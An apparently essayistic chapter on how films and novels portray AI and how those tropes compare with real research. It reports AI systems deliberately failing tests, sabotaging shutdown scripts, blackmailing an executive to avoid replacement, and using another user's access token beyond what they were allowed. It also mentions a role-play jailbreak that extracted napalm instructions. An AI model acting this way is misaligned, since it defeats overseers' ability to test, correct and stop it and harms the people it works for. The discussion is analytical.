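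Agents also go beyond what they are authorised to do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported in the system card, a document on the model's abilities and faults, that the model was sometimes too eager to finish a task. Once, when it lacked the credentials for a job on the code-sharing site GitHub, it found another user's access token and used it without asking. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR judged that they did this mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

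Some models deceive the people evaluating them. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, described an experiment in which o3 read that its developers would not deploy a model that did too well on a chemistry test. o3 then deliberately got some answers wrong. Across a range of tests, further training cut o3's rate of hidden misbehaviour from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The training also made the model more likely to notice when it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

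A 2025 experiment by Palisade Research resembled HAL's situation. The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on working. When told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later investigated and concluded that the models were probably confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the sabotage stopped.

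These results partly support both the sceptics and the worriers. The models showed no sign of hating anyone, and a clearer instruction fixed the problem. But o3 did interfere with its own shutdown. It did not need to fear death or reason like Omohundro's robot to do so, because training that rewards finishing tasks could produce the same behaviour in a model that never considers its own future.

One experiment did produce behaviour like that of a film villain. In June 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and several models from other companies did so about as often. The researchers had written the scenario with a secret, a deadline and few other ways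 out, much as a screenwriter would, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have been repeating what they had learned from stories about AI. But the behaviour is hard to dismiss as an act put on for a test. In a version where the model first considered whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

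Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values and dispositions. Developers have since trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models can easily produce the language of fear, pride or affection. A machine that pleads for its life in human terms, as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is therefore more realistic than it seemed in 1968, although its words may not reveal why it acts as it does.

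### A thriller without a villain

*WarGames* (1983) is a successful thriller whose machine bears no ill will towards anyone. After a drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys, the US military hands control of its missiles to WOPR, a computer that constantly runs simulated wars and learns from them. David Lightman, a teenager searching for computer games, dials into it by accident and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, in which he plays the Soviet side. WOPR doesn't distinguish the game from reality. It keeps playing after David's connection breaks and shows the generals false signs of a Soviet attack. When they decide not to retaliate, it tries to work out the launch codes itself. They can't unplug it, because the missiles will launch if it goes dead.

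WOPR's goal in *WarGames* is to win the game it was built to play. It is much closer to Omohundro's chess robot than to Skynet. Like o3 when it altered the timer, it pursues a high score in a way that would horrify the people who set the task. The hostility comes from the human characters. An engineer trusts the machine too much, the FBI takes David for a spy, and the generals nearly start a war over a false alarm. The film cost $12 million and earned about $125 million, so a large audience was happy to watch a conflict in which the machine had no human motive.

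The writers still had to end the conflict in under two hours. David and the computer's inventor get WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can force a win. WOPR then simulates every nuclear war it can devise, finds that none has a winner, and gives up. It has learned only that it can't win, though audiences tend to think it has learned that war is wrong. If one of its strategies had worked, it would have had no reason to stop.

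## The hero must be able to win, so the AI has a weak point

The plot of *WarGames* needs a reason for WOPR to stop, and noughts and crosses provides it. Any story that sets people against a stronger machine needs a way for them to win, and over the decades writers have settled on a handful, none of which require a person to outthink the machine.

### Five ways to beat a stronger machine

In some stories, the AI's weak point is an off switch that someone can reach. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Bowman gets back into the ship through an emergency airlock, walks to HAL's modules and pulls them out. Engineers can cut the power to a real data centre, but a machine much cleverer than its keepers might stop them first. Vinge's 1993 essay, which also considers how to confine a superhuman machine, asks readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with the outside, by captors who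 think a million times more slowly. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of his own time. Four of those years would be about two minutes for the captors. Vinge assumes, though, that the prisoner can act on his ideas. He may be able to trick his captors if he can talk to them, but thinking faster might not help him escape from a sealed cell.

Another device puts the whole threat in one place. In *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer called VIKI directs household robots as they take over Chicago. The hero injects microscopic machines into VIKI's core, and all the robots become harmless at once. A present-day AI model has no such core, since a company can run many instances of it in several data centres. A model's weights are the numbers set by training. If only the company has them, it can still withdraw the model everywhere. If someone has published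 or stolen them, anyone with suitable hardware can start another copy.

A machine may also break down over a contradiction. In *Logan's Run* (1976), the computer that runs a domed city asks Logan about Sanctuary, a refuge for people who have fled, and he answers that it doesn't exist. The computer scans his mind, finds that he is telling the truth, can't accept the answer and overloads, and the city's buildings explode. In the *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd" (1967), the crew disable an android by telling it that everything Harry Mudd says is a lie, after which Mudd says that he is lying. Real software doesn't behave like this. A program that can't finish a calculation reports an error or runs until somebody stops it, and a chatbot given the liar paradox responds by explaining it.

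Strange inputs do defeat real AI systems, however. The robots in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) short-circuit because they can't decide whether the family's pug is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported a comparable weakness in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of their games, although human amateurs could beat this opponent. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned its trick, which exploits KataGo's failure to notice that a large ring of its own stones is in danger. He won 14 games out of 15 against KataGo without a computer's help. So a machine that plays better than any human can still have a weak point that a person can use. But the researchers found it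 by running a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo, while a film hero usually has to guess the weak point and gets only one attempt.

Some heroes win by appealing to the machine's feelings. In *Transcendence* (2014), Evelyn Caster uploads the mind of her dying husband, Will, who then grows too powerful for governments to control. She persuades him to take in a virus that he knows will destroy him. This is fairly plausible for a copy of a human mind, but less so for a machine that never loved anyone. The plot needs a plea that makes the machine accept a restriction. Chatbots do respond to emotional pleas, because they have learned from human writing, but a plea can make them drop restrictions instead. In 2023, a user got a chatbot on Discord to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother who used to work in a napalm factory.

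If no weakness suits the plot, the writer can leave out the machine's best moves. In the first two Terminator films, Skynet has a time machine but sends back only one assassin per film. It is also at war with survivors who need air, food and clean water. Skynet needs none of these, yet it hunts people with guns and lasers and never tries poison or disease. The scripts don't explain why, and few viewers ask, because they came to see a chase.

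A fictional AI needs a weak point even if it has already won. *5 Great Movies Where An Evil AI Successfully Destroys The World* (Staniforth, 2026) includes *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. In both, the machines ruined the world before the main fight begins, and the story follows people who are still resisting. Staniforth points out that the machines of *The Matrix* created their own worst enemy, Agent Smith. By the third film he threatens them as well as humanity, so they need Neo, the human hero, who can then bargain for peace.

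### Why writers can't plan for a superior mind

Writers use these devices partly to please the audience and partly because they would otherwise have to work out what a superintelligence using all its abilities would do. Vernor Vinge learned early in his career that this might be impossible. His story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have amplified, and he thought the important sequel would be about the first amplified human. He never wrote it. When he tried something similar, John W. Campbell, the editor of the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

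*Vinge law*, a reference entry on the site GreaterWrong, quotes Vinge's account of Campbell's rejection letter. Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage or show them as children or in disguise. He adds that they could wait until the superman is senile, an option Campbell never mentioned to him. The entry also mentions having a catastrophe reduce a superhuman character to an ordinary level, and Vinge's crippled traveller Tunç Blumenthal fits that description. Campbell was rejecting a story about a person, but an author who can't imagine the thoughts of an amplified human is no better placed to imagine those of a machine.

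By 1993 Vinge thought that hard science fiction had run into this difficulty, which his essay calls an "opaque wall", and that the wall was getting closer. He says writers could once place unimaginable minds millions of years away, but now even a story about an empire spanning a few planets seemed to be set after the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with his added comments, Vinge (2013) remarks that readers can sort modern space adventures by how their writers deal with superhuman machines. He admits that he and his colleagues have a "bag of tricks" for ruling such machines out or keeping them away from the plot.

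Vinge's best solution is in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which is set in a galaxy where the laws of physics limit how intelligent anything can be, and the limit is lower nearer the centre. When a malevolent superintelligence spreads from the outer regions, the characters set off an ancient device that pushes the low-intelligence zone outwards until it covers the superintelligence. Vinge knew the problem well and still gave his superintelligence a weak point, but the characters win by using the galaxy's physics rather than by outwitting their enemy.

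Like Cramer, Yudkowsky says that characters can't be much smarter than their authors, a rule he calls Vinge's Law. *Vinge law* lists three ways he thinks a writer can cheat a little. The writer can plant something in an early chapter that the character will need later, choose only puzzles that the character can solve, or decide that a clever-sounding plan works, although many such plans fail in real life. Authors also have plenty of time. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months to devise.

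Extra time helps a writer depict a faster mind but not a deeper one, so novelists have a particular reason to prefer fast minds. Vinge calls a mind that is like ours but runs much faster "weakly superhuman", and he suspects that "strong superhumanity" would be something else. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He thinks many speculations about superintelligence are really about the weak kind.

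Under Vinge's Law, a writer can still truthfully say that a machine would win. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue. But ordinary players who can't predict a single move can still be sure that it would beat them. A forecaster needs to know only who would win, but the author of a scene needs the moves too. Sometimes the author can borrow them. When HAL beats Frank Poole at chess in *2001*, Kubrick uses the position from a 1910 game between two people in Hamburg. There is no record of a superintelligence taking over the world, so the screenwriter has to invent both its plan and the hero's. The two plans are therefore likely to be about equally clever, however intelligent the machine is supposed to be.

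### How narrow the range of close contests is

Suspense requires a contest that either side could win. Chess ratings give an idea of how quickly such contests disappear as one side improves. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results. If the weaker player is *d* points behind, that player's expected score is

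1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a gap of 400 points, 10<sup>400/400</sup> is 10, so the weaker player can expect 1/11 of a point per game, or about 9 percent. For 800 points the figure is 1/101, or about 1 percent. Every further 400 points divides the weaker side's odds by ten.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
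| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

A player must be rated within about 190 points of a stronger opponent to expect at least a quarter of the match score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program gains 100 rating points a year on the best human. It will go from 190 points behind to 190 points ahead in less than four years, and matches before or after that period will have little suspense. In chess the period lasted about a decade. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch by one point. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 without losing a game.

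A film hero usually has to win more than once. If there are no draws and the hero has a 24 percent chance of winning each of three fights, the chance of winning all three is about 1.4 percent. A player rated 800 points below an opponent will still occasionally win, and a writer is entitled to tell the story of that win. But if nearly every studio tells that story and none covers the other ninety-nine games, audiences will greatly overestimate the hero's chances.

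Chess is a misleading model in some ways, and most of the differences favour the defenders. Chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people start with the power stations, the factories, the armies and the buildings that house the AI's computers. A grandmaster who gives up a queen before the first move can lose to a much weaker player. An AI also has no single rating. It may be far better than people at finding flaws in software and much worse at running a factory, so the defenders can try to shift the contest to tasks they do better.

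Numbers can make up for some lack of skill. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports on an online game between the world's top-ranked player and more than 143,000 people playing as one side. The crowd forced a draw after 32 moves, and Carlsen said that it had played "very, very sound chess". Large crowds don't always do this well. According to Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 the year before, and Carlsen won a similar game against Norway in 2014. An AI can also have the advantage of numbers, because it can run as thousands of instances.

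The defenders can also use AI. In 1993 Vinge recommended teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, and a player with a copy of the opponent's program is no longer 800 points behind. If the defenders' AI is 100 points weaker than the attacker's, the formula gives them 36 percent instead of 1 percent. The defenders have to trust their AI, though, and it may have the same faults as the attacker's if the two were trained in similar ways. The rating formula therefore can't predict how likely people are to lose to an AI. It does show that a close fight requires two sides of nearly equal strength, and a writer can simply make them equal.

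### The lone hero and the lone inventor

For a few people to beat a machine on screen, the outcome has to depend on a few people. The Terminator films treat history almost as if it always worked this way. Skynet expects to win the war by killing one woman before she has a son. In *Terminator 2* the heroes hope to prevent the war by stopping one engineer, Miles Dyson, whose work will lead to Skynet. He helps them destroy his research and dies doing it. The plot of *Terminator 3* (2003) required the war to happen after all, so its writers had the military continue the work. The demand for a sequel thus led to a more believable account of how technology develops.

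*Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) studies how films portray AI's inventors. Of 1,413 films selected by revenue or prizes, 142 featured AI, dating from 1920 to 2020. In 86 of these, the AI had identifiable makers, 116 in all. The study classes 38 of the makers as geniuses and 14 as prodigies or precocious children. Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man* (2008) and its sequels, designs a circuit board at the age of four and as an adult solves time travel in one night. In 19 films the maker builds a human-like AI to satisfy a personal desire, such as replacing someone he has lost.

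The researchers were mainly interested in gender. Only 9 of the 116 makers (8 percent) were female, while by the researchers' figures women are 22 percent of the people who work in AI. Of the 38 geniuses, 37 were male. The researchers did not count how many makers worked alone, but many of the makers don't fit the picture of the lone genius. Two-thirds were not geniuses. A corporation made the AI in 32 films, and in 10 of those no individual scientist was in charge. In a separate count, 10 films had an AI from a military organisation.

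But a film can include a company without showing people working together. Nathan in *Ex Machina* runs a giant search-engine business, yet he builds Ava by himself in a house that visitors can reach only by helicopter. In the other 56 films with AI, Cave and colleagues found no identifiable maker. This fits the interviews in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, where participants felt that the familiar stories feature evil AI, aliens or "invisible programmers". Either way, the audience rarely sees the large team that would build such a system. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science-fiction films, traces the solitary scientist who works "alone and in isolated laboratories" back to medieval ideas about secretive alchemists.

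Organisations do most real AI development. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4, its 2023 flagship language model, name more than 200 people. Before the release, OpenAI had over 50 outside specialists look for dangerous behaviour, and the evaluation team that later became METR tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The British government has run its own institute for testing advanced models since 2023. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary procedures for managing AI risk.

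When these organisations fail, the failure tends to be slow and hard to dramatise, such as a test nobody thought to run or a rule adopted two years late. Competition can undermine them too. Vinge argues that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it less capable, so rivals would gain by building a less restricted one. He thinks a government that bans the technology only ensures that somebody else gets it first. If he is right, removing one researcher like Miles Dyson achieves nothing. He may be too pessimistic about bans, since many countries forbid human reproductive cloning and nobody is known to have done it.

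Some individuals do have a large influence. Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes at Meta, backed the company's 2023 decision to let outsiders download the weights of its language model Llama 2, and no later executive can recall those copies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. His return shows how much one executive could matter, but he got his job back because hundreds of other people acted together.

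Stanislav Petrov came close to being a real lone hero. In September 1983, a few months after *WarGames* opened, he was on duty when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. He judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. Nobody knows whether his superiors would otherwise have retaliated. Petrov, Zuckerberg and Altman all had influence because of their positions in organisations, whereas film heroes are more often outsiders, such as a teenager with a modem.

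### A film in which the machine wins

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), directed by Joseph Sargent from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, uses several of the usual devices for defeating an AI, and all of them fail. The US government gives control of its nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a radioactive moat, so nobody can reach an off switch. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. When the two governments cut the link in alarm, each machine launches a missile at the other's country. The governments reconnect them in time for Colossus to intercept the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town.

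Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, then tries to get control back. His colleague Cleo Markham pretends to be his mistress so that they can pass on plans in bed, where Colossus allows them privacy. Programmers feed Colossus a doctored test program that should overload it, but it survives and has them shot. Technicians secretly begin to replace the missiles' detonators with fakes, and Colossus lets them carry on for a while. Then, in a worldwide broadcast, it offers humanity a choice between peace with plenty and "the peace of unburied dead", and it detonates two missiles, killing thousands. Afterwards it predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and the film ends with him answering "Never!"

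The screenwriter, James Bridges, avoids the difficulty that Campbell described. Colossus doesn't need a plan that no human could have thought of, because it already controls the missiles and can watch nearly everyone. It doesn't need a human grievance either, because it takes power by doing its assigned job of preventing war more thoroughly than its makers wanted. The rest is more conventional, with one great machine and one great inventor. Colossus orders Guardian's designer killed as redundant but keeps Forbin alive, which gives it someone to talk to.

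Critics mostly liked the film, but it cost $2 million and took about $309,000 in the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked. *WarGames* earned $125 million thirteen years later. The film may have done badly because audiences dislike seeing people lose, but this is only one case. Its lack of major stars and Universal's decision to first release it as a test with no publicity could also explain the result.

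Jones ended Colossus's rule in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), in which Martians help to disable it. In the third novel, the Martians turn out to want half of the Earth's oxygen.

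## People must still matter, even beside a benevolent superintelligence

A friendly superintelligence is almost as hard to write about as a hostile one. If it does everything better than people can, the human characters' decisions won't affect the outcome. If a plague breaks out, for example, the machine cures it before a doctor can help. Audiences want characters whose choices have consequences, so the writer has to find something the machine can't do, won't do or should never have done.

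Yudkowsky finds the same problem in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children and a magical lion, Aslan, overthrow a witch. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he points out that Aslan gathers the army and beats the witch himself, so "the kids are just along for the ride". He thinks the plot would make more sense without the lion, but a writer whose subject is superintelligence can't leave the superintelligence out.

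### Work outside paradise

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set most of his science fiction in and around the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its starships and enormous artificial habitats. There is no money, nobody has to work, and people live for 350 to 400 years.

In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), his account of how this society works, Banks acknowledges that the Minds don't need people. Humans aboard a starship rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Citizens vote on whatever issue anyone raises, but a machine usually carries out the decision. Even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers suggest a detour to see a supernova. If a factory needs intelligent supervision, the Culture can adjust the amount to suit the number of people who want to do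 it.

The Minds keep people around more because of what Minds are like than because of anything people contribute. Other AIs design Minds to want to live, seek experience and enjoy thinking. Banks argues that such a mind would hate a uniform universe with nothing left to understand, and that AIs might well agree to help the civilisation that created them. The people have everything except a reason to feel useful, and they rely for that on Contact, which deals with other civilisations, and its dirty-tricks department, Special Circumstances. Most citizens never work for either, but Contact's good works let them feel "vicariously useful".

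The novels need more than vicarious usefulness, because their plots require someone to go on the mission. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Jernau Gurgeh is a champion game player who is bored with his comfortable life. Special Circumstances sends him to an empire that chooses its ruler through a vast and complicated game, where he can lose and losing would matter.

Banks told the researcher Jude Roberts (2014), in a 2010 interview, that he invented the Culture to solve a plot problem. He was preparing to write *Use of Weapons* and wanted its hero, a brilliant warrior called Zakalwe, to be on the side of the good guys, so he gave him an employer that was "basically on the side of the angels" but willing to use people like him. Banks started with the human agent rather than working out whether superintelligences would need one.

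The post *The Culture novels as a dystopia* argues that the Minds could build artificial bodies that would outperform any human agent in the books, which makes Special Circumstances a sham. Banks does give the Minds one reason to consult people. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), a few dozen humans among trillions have hunches as reliable as a Mind's forecasts. This talent gives a person something to do in the plot, but Banks offers little reason to expect that humans would have it.

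He doesn't always keep his human characters important, though. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review, observes that in some of the novels, including *Excession*, the real action takes place "far above the main characters". Those books are truer to the essay, and Banks could write them because his Minds are witty and quarrelsome enough to carry scenes themselves.

### Machines that hide, hold back or leave

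In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines manage the world economy in 2052. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices they have begun to make small errors. He suspects that an anti-Machine group, the Society for Humanity, is disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he wants to suppress it. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him the errors are deliberate. The Machines have been slightly harming members of the Society to protect their position, so that they can keep guiding humanity. They hide this because people would be angry if they knew.

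Asimov makes the loss of human control the solution to a mystery, so Byerley can discover it even though he can't reverse it. The story implies that people could keep their elections and high offices long after these had stopped deciding anything. That is easier to believe than a robot war because it doesn't require a military defeat. Calvin is untroubled, because she thinks economic and natural forces always controlled humanity's future anyway. But people could sometimes change those forces or prepare for them, and it is much harder to outmanoeuvre a ruler that has already allowed for disobedience.

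The 2004 film *I, Robot* borrows from Asimov the idea of machines that take control for humanity's good, but the film's AI, VIKI, uses force and loses to the hero. Asimov's 1950 magazine story "The Evitable Conflict" ends with the Machines still in charge.

Other friendly machines are powerful but give people only limited help. In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), Harold Finch builds a computer that watches everyone and predicts violent crimes. To protect people's privacy, he allows it to give his team only a Social Security number. The team must work out whether that person will be a victim or a killer, which gives each episode a mystery. The limit also means people die when the team guesses wrong, and a real designer would have to show that protecting privacy justified those deaths.

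A superintelligence can also go away, as the AIs in *Her* (2013) do, leaving people to each other's company. In Banks's novels, advanced civilisations can "Sublime", or leave the material universe, which removes older powers that might make the Culture irrelevant. He told Roberts that the Culture stays behind to do good because Subliming is ultimately selfish. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* calls Subliming "a big literary dodge". Departure is also a weak basis for a forecast, because the people who built one superintelligence could presumably build another.

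### Paradise as a trap

Many writers let the machine succeed and then reveal what is wrong with its success, so that the human characters can matter by escaping. In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), people have spent 700 years on a luxury starship where robots meet every need. They have grown so fat and weak that they travel in hovering chairs. The ship's autopilot, following an old secret order, keeps them from returning to Earth until the captain gets to his feet and switches it off.

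Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* treats the problem more seriously. Williams began planning it in 1982 but put it aside for more than a decade because he had no idea how to end it. In the novel he wrote in 1994, a computer called Prime Intellect obeys Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which put protecting people first and obeying them second. It learns to control matter and makes everyone immortal. Caroline was dying of cancer when the machine saved her. About six hundred years later, she passes the time by arranging elaborate deaths for herself, and the machine always restores her. She learns that Prime Intellect has destroyed distant alien life as a possible threat to humanity. She then finds Lawrence, its creator, who can't control it, and works out how to make it undo everything. The two of them wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people.

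By most standards, Caroline's revolt is a terrible choice, since she gives up an immortal humanity for one couple and their children. But a badly designed set of rules imprisons her, and the novel doesn't show that every machine-run paradise would be as empty as hers. In the later essay *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams treats the machine's goal system as a mistake by its programmer, Lawrence, and says that Lawrence lacked later work that might have prevented it.

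*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by a writer who uses the name Iceman, is based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. A games company builds CelestAI, an AI version of the show's Princess Celestia, and gives it one drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI persuades people to upload their minds into a virtual world, where they live happily as ponies. It may not upload anyone without consent, so each character still has one important choice to make. But according to the storytelling wiki TV Tropes, it understands people so well that it could arrange events until almost anyone agreed. It also consumes other inhabited planets for their resources.

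Some readers took Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* for wish-fulfilment and had to be told it was cosmic horror. The mistake is understandable, because the uploaded people really are happy. The horror lies in what happens to everyone else, and in how little a person's consent means when the other party can predict and shape it. The post *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) objects that no existing AI resembled CelestAI and that none was really an agent. The point about agents is now out of date, since developers sell systems that work on their own for hours, though they still don't build these systems by writing in a single goal, as Iceman's programmers do.

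### Whether people would be of any use

Stories about friendly AI usually assume that people will have something to contribute. An economic argument for this, comparative advantage, came up in the comments on *Amputation of Destiny*. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a person can make one widget or one gadget. If the person makes a widget, the Mind can use the time it saves to make two more gadgets, so the person's work has some value even though the Mind is better at both jobs.

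The commenter who supplied these numbers also pointed out that people need food, space and energy, which might run another machine instead. Two Minds that divide their time equally produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets between them, while a Mind and a person produce only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If the choice is between supporting a person and running a second Mind, choosing the person means giving up 499 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Comparative advantage therefore gives people a use, but it can't guarantee that their work will cover the resources they need, and in the Culture they depend on the Minds' goodwill.

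*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) starts from a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, the end of paid work, from deep redundancy, in which even self-improvement is pointless. There would be no need to study if a machine could edit the knowledge into your brain, or to exercise if tiny robots could keep you fit while you slept. The passengers in *WALL-E* are drawn fat to show at a glance that something has gone wrong, but people with nothing to do might be in excellent health.

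Bostrom is fairly optimistic about life in this condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* orders his suggestions by how much a person demands from life. Someone who only wants to enjoy it can have pleasure, art and endless cups of tea. Someone who wants a challenge can play sports or climb Everest, since climbers already don't count a helicopter ride to the summit as climbing it. Someone who wants to make a difference could climb because a friend has promised to be sad if they don't, which the reviewer finds gimmicky. People who reject even that could turn to religious rituals, or to honoring a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her, which a robot can't do for them.

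The reviewer doubts that sport would survive if a computer could predict each weightlifter's best lift from genes and training. He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, zones where the machines don't help and a fall can kill. Fiction also uses the device of a machine that holds back, but novelists can skip the question of whether the machine should come if a climber dying in a crevasse changes her mind and calls for help.

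Philosophers also disagree about whether a life needs to be useful to be meaningful. Hammerton sets out Thaddeus Metz's theory, which requires a meaningful life to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Nobody in Bostrom's utopia could meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that this view is plausible but doesn't defend it against its rivals or say how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

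Yudkowsky criticizes Banks's solution, charity, more than he criticizes the Minds themselves. He thinks a life is either good enough to need no justification or in need of change, and that charity can't fix it if a Mind could do the same work better and faster. He also asks what happens when there is nobody left to rescue. In his view, the problem is that "the humans need to be needed", and the Minds don't need them. He would rather keep superintelligent persons off humanity's playing field, at least at first, and let people become more intelligent at a comfortable pace.

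### Contented futures and dull books

Good outcomes are hard to write stories about, regardless of how likely they are. In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky recalls that he couldn't write fiction as a child because he made things go well for his characters. He later learned from the novelist Orson Scott Card that "Stories are about people's pain." For years, Yudkowsky assumed that if superintelligence turned out well it would be "the end of all stories", which gave writers a reason not to depict it.

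He later concluded that the best story and the best life must meet different standards. Most people live for decades without assassins shooting at them and don't feel that anything is missing. A novel needs a flaw in its machine-made paradise much as a war film needs a human victory, so neither the flaw nor the victory is much evidence about the future. The same caution applies to cheerful books like Banks's, where people are useful because the plot needs them.

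However, Yudkowsky thinks we can learn something from failing to think of a story. He had been imagining a superintelligence as a genie that granted each person's wishes, and he now suspects that he couldn't write about that world partly because he wouldn't want to live in it. The Astral Codex Ten review of *Deep Utopia* complains that the book contains several short stories but none set in its utopia. The reviewer thinks writing one would be a fair test of Bostrom's ideas, and isn't sure that he could. But if George Orwell was right that people can imagine happiness only as relief from pain or effort, even a wonderful life might make a dull story.

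### Stories about what people value

Banks might have replied that he was never making a forecast. He opened his essay by warning that the Culture is "only a story", and he told Roberts that he wasn't terribly interested in debates about AI. He called stories and games "rehearsals for life". Bostrom defends his own speculation on similar grounds, comparing utopia to a "philosophical particle accelerator", whose extreme conditions help us study what our values are made of. On this view, *Prime Intellect* can succeed without a plausible computer if it makes readers ask whether they would miss danger and what they would give up to have it back.

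This is a good defence of the novels as long as readers draw only that kind of conclusion. But in the same essay Banks also called AI "probably inevitable" and argued that AIs might willingly cooperate with people. Those claims need reasons that don't depend on his plots.

A story can mislead even as a way to study values, because it changes many things at once. Caroline lives without danger or death, but also under a machine that has destroyed alien life and that no one can control. A reader who sympathises with her revolt may be reacting to any of these. Yudkowsky isolates one factor when he asks, about the Culture, whether you would prefer to have the same health, wealth, freedom and long life without any Minds above you. His *31 Laws of Fun* also advises writers to imagine a typical day for someone who has had time to get used to utopia, instead of the moment when the good news arrives.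 Williams opens his novel six centuries after the change, so Caroline has had that time, but he shows very few of her ordinary days.

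## A cast needs characters, so the AI is one individual with a name

Prime Intellect, CelestAI and the Culture's Minds have little in common, but each is a single being with a name, a voice and one continuous memory, as are HAL, Skynet and Colossus. Audiences can keep track of only a few characters, and they tell them apart by name, face and way of speaking. A promise or a grudge makes sense only if the character who acts on it is the one who made the promise or suffered the injury. The audience must also know whose plan the hero is fighting, and one machine with one recognisable motive makes that clear.

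The Borg in *Star Trek* show what happens when writers try to do without an individual character. In their first episode, in 1989, they were a collective with no leader, which made them frightening but left the heroes nobody to argue with. The next year, they captured Captain Picard and made him their spokesman. The film *First Contact* (1996) gave them a Queen, who flirts with one of the heroes, explains her plans and dies at the end.

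In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL has an identical twin on Earth. When HAL reports an antenna fault, Mission Control consults the twin, which finds that he is wrong. The twin never speaks, and the film uses it only to cast doubt on HAL. Present-day AI systems typically run as many copies at once, so a story about them would have many twins.

### One model, many instances

All instances of a model use the same weights, which normally don't change while people are using it. Each instance works from its own context, which is text that includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. An instance answering a tax question can't see the wedding speech another is writing unless the developer has given them shared notes. The software usually chooses each word partly at random, so two instances with identical instructions can soon be doing different things. Companies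 also give instances different instructions and names, and even the name can affect how a model behaves.

An instance isn't a particular machine either, because one server works on many conversations at once, and different servers can produce successive replies in the same conversation. Instances can also start other instances. OpenAI says it trains its leading models to launch a few subagents, give them parts of a job and exchange information with them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on one of its internal platforms.

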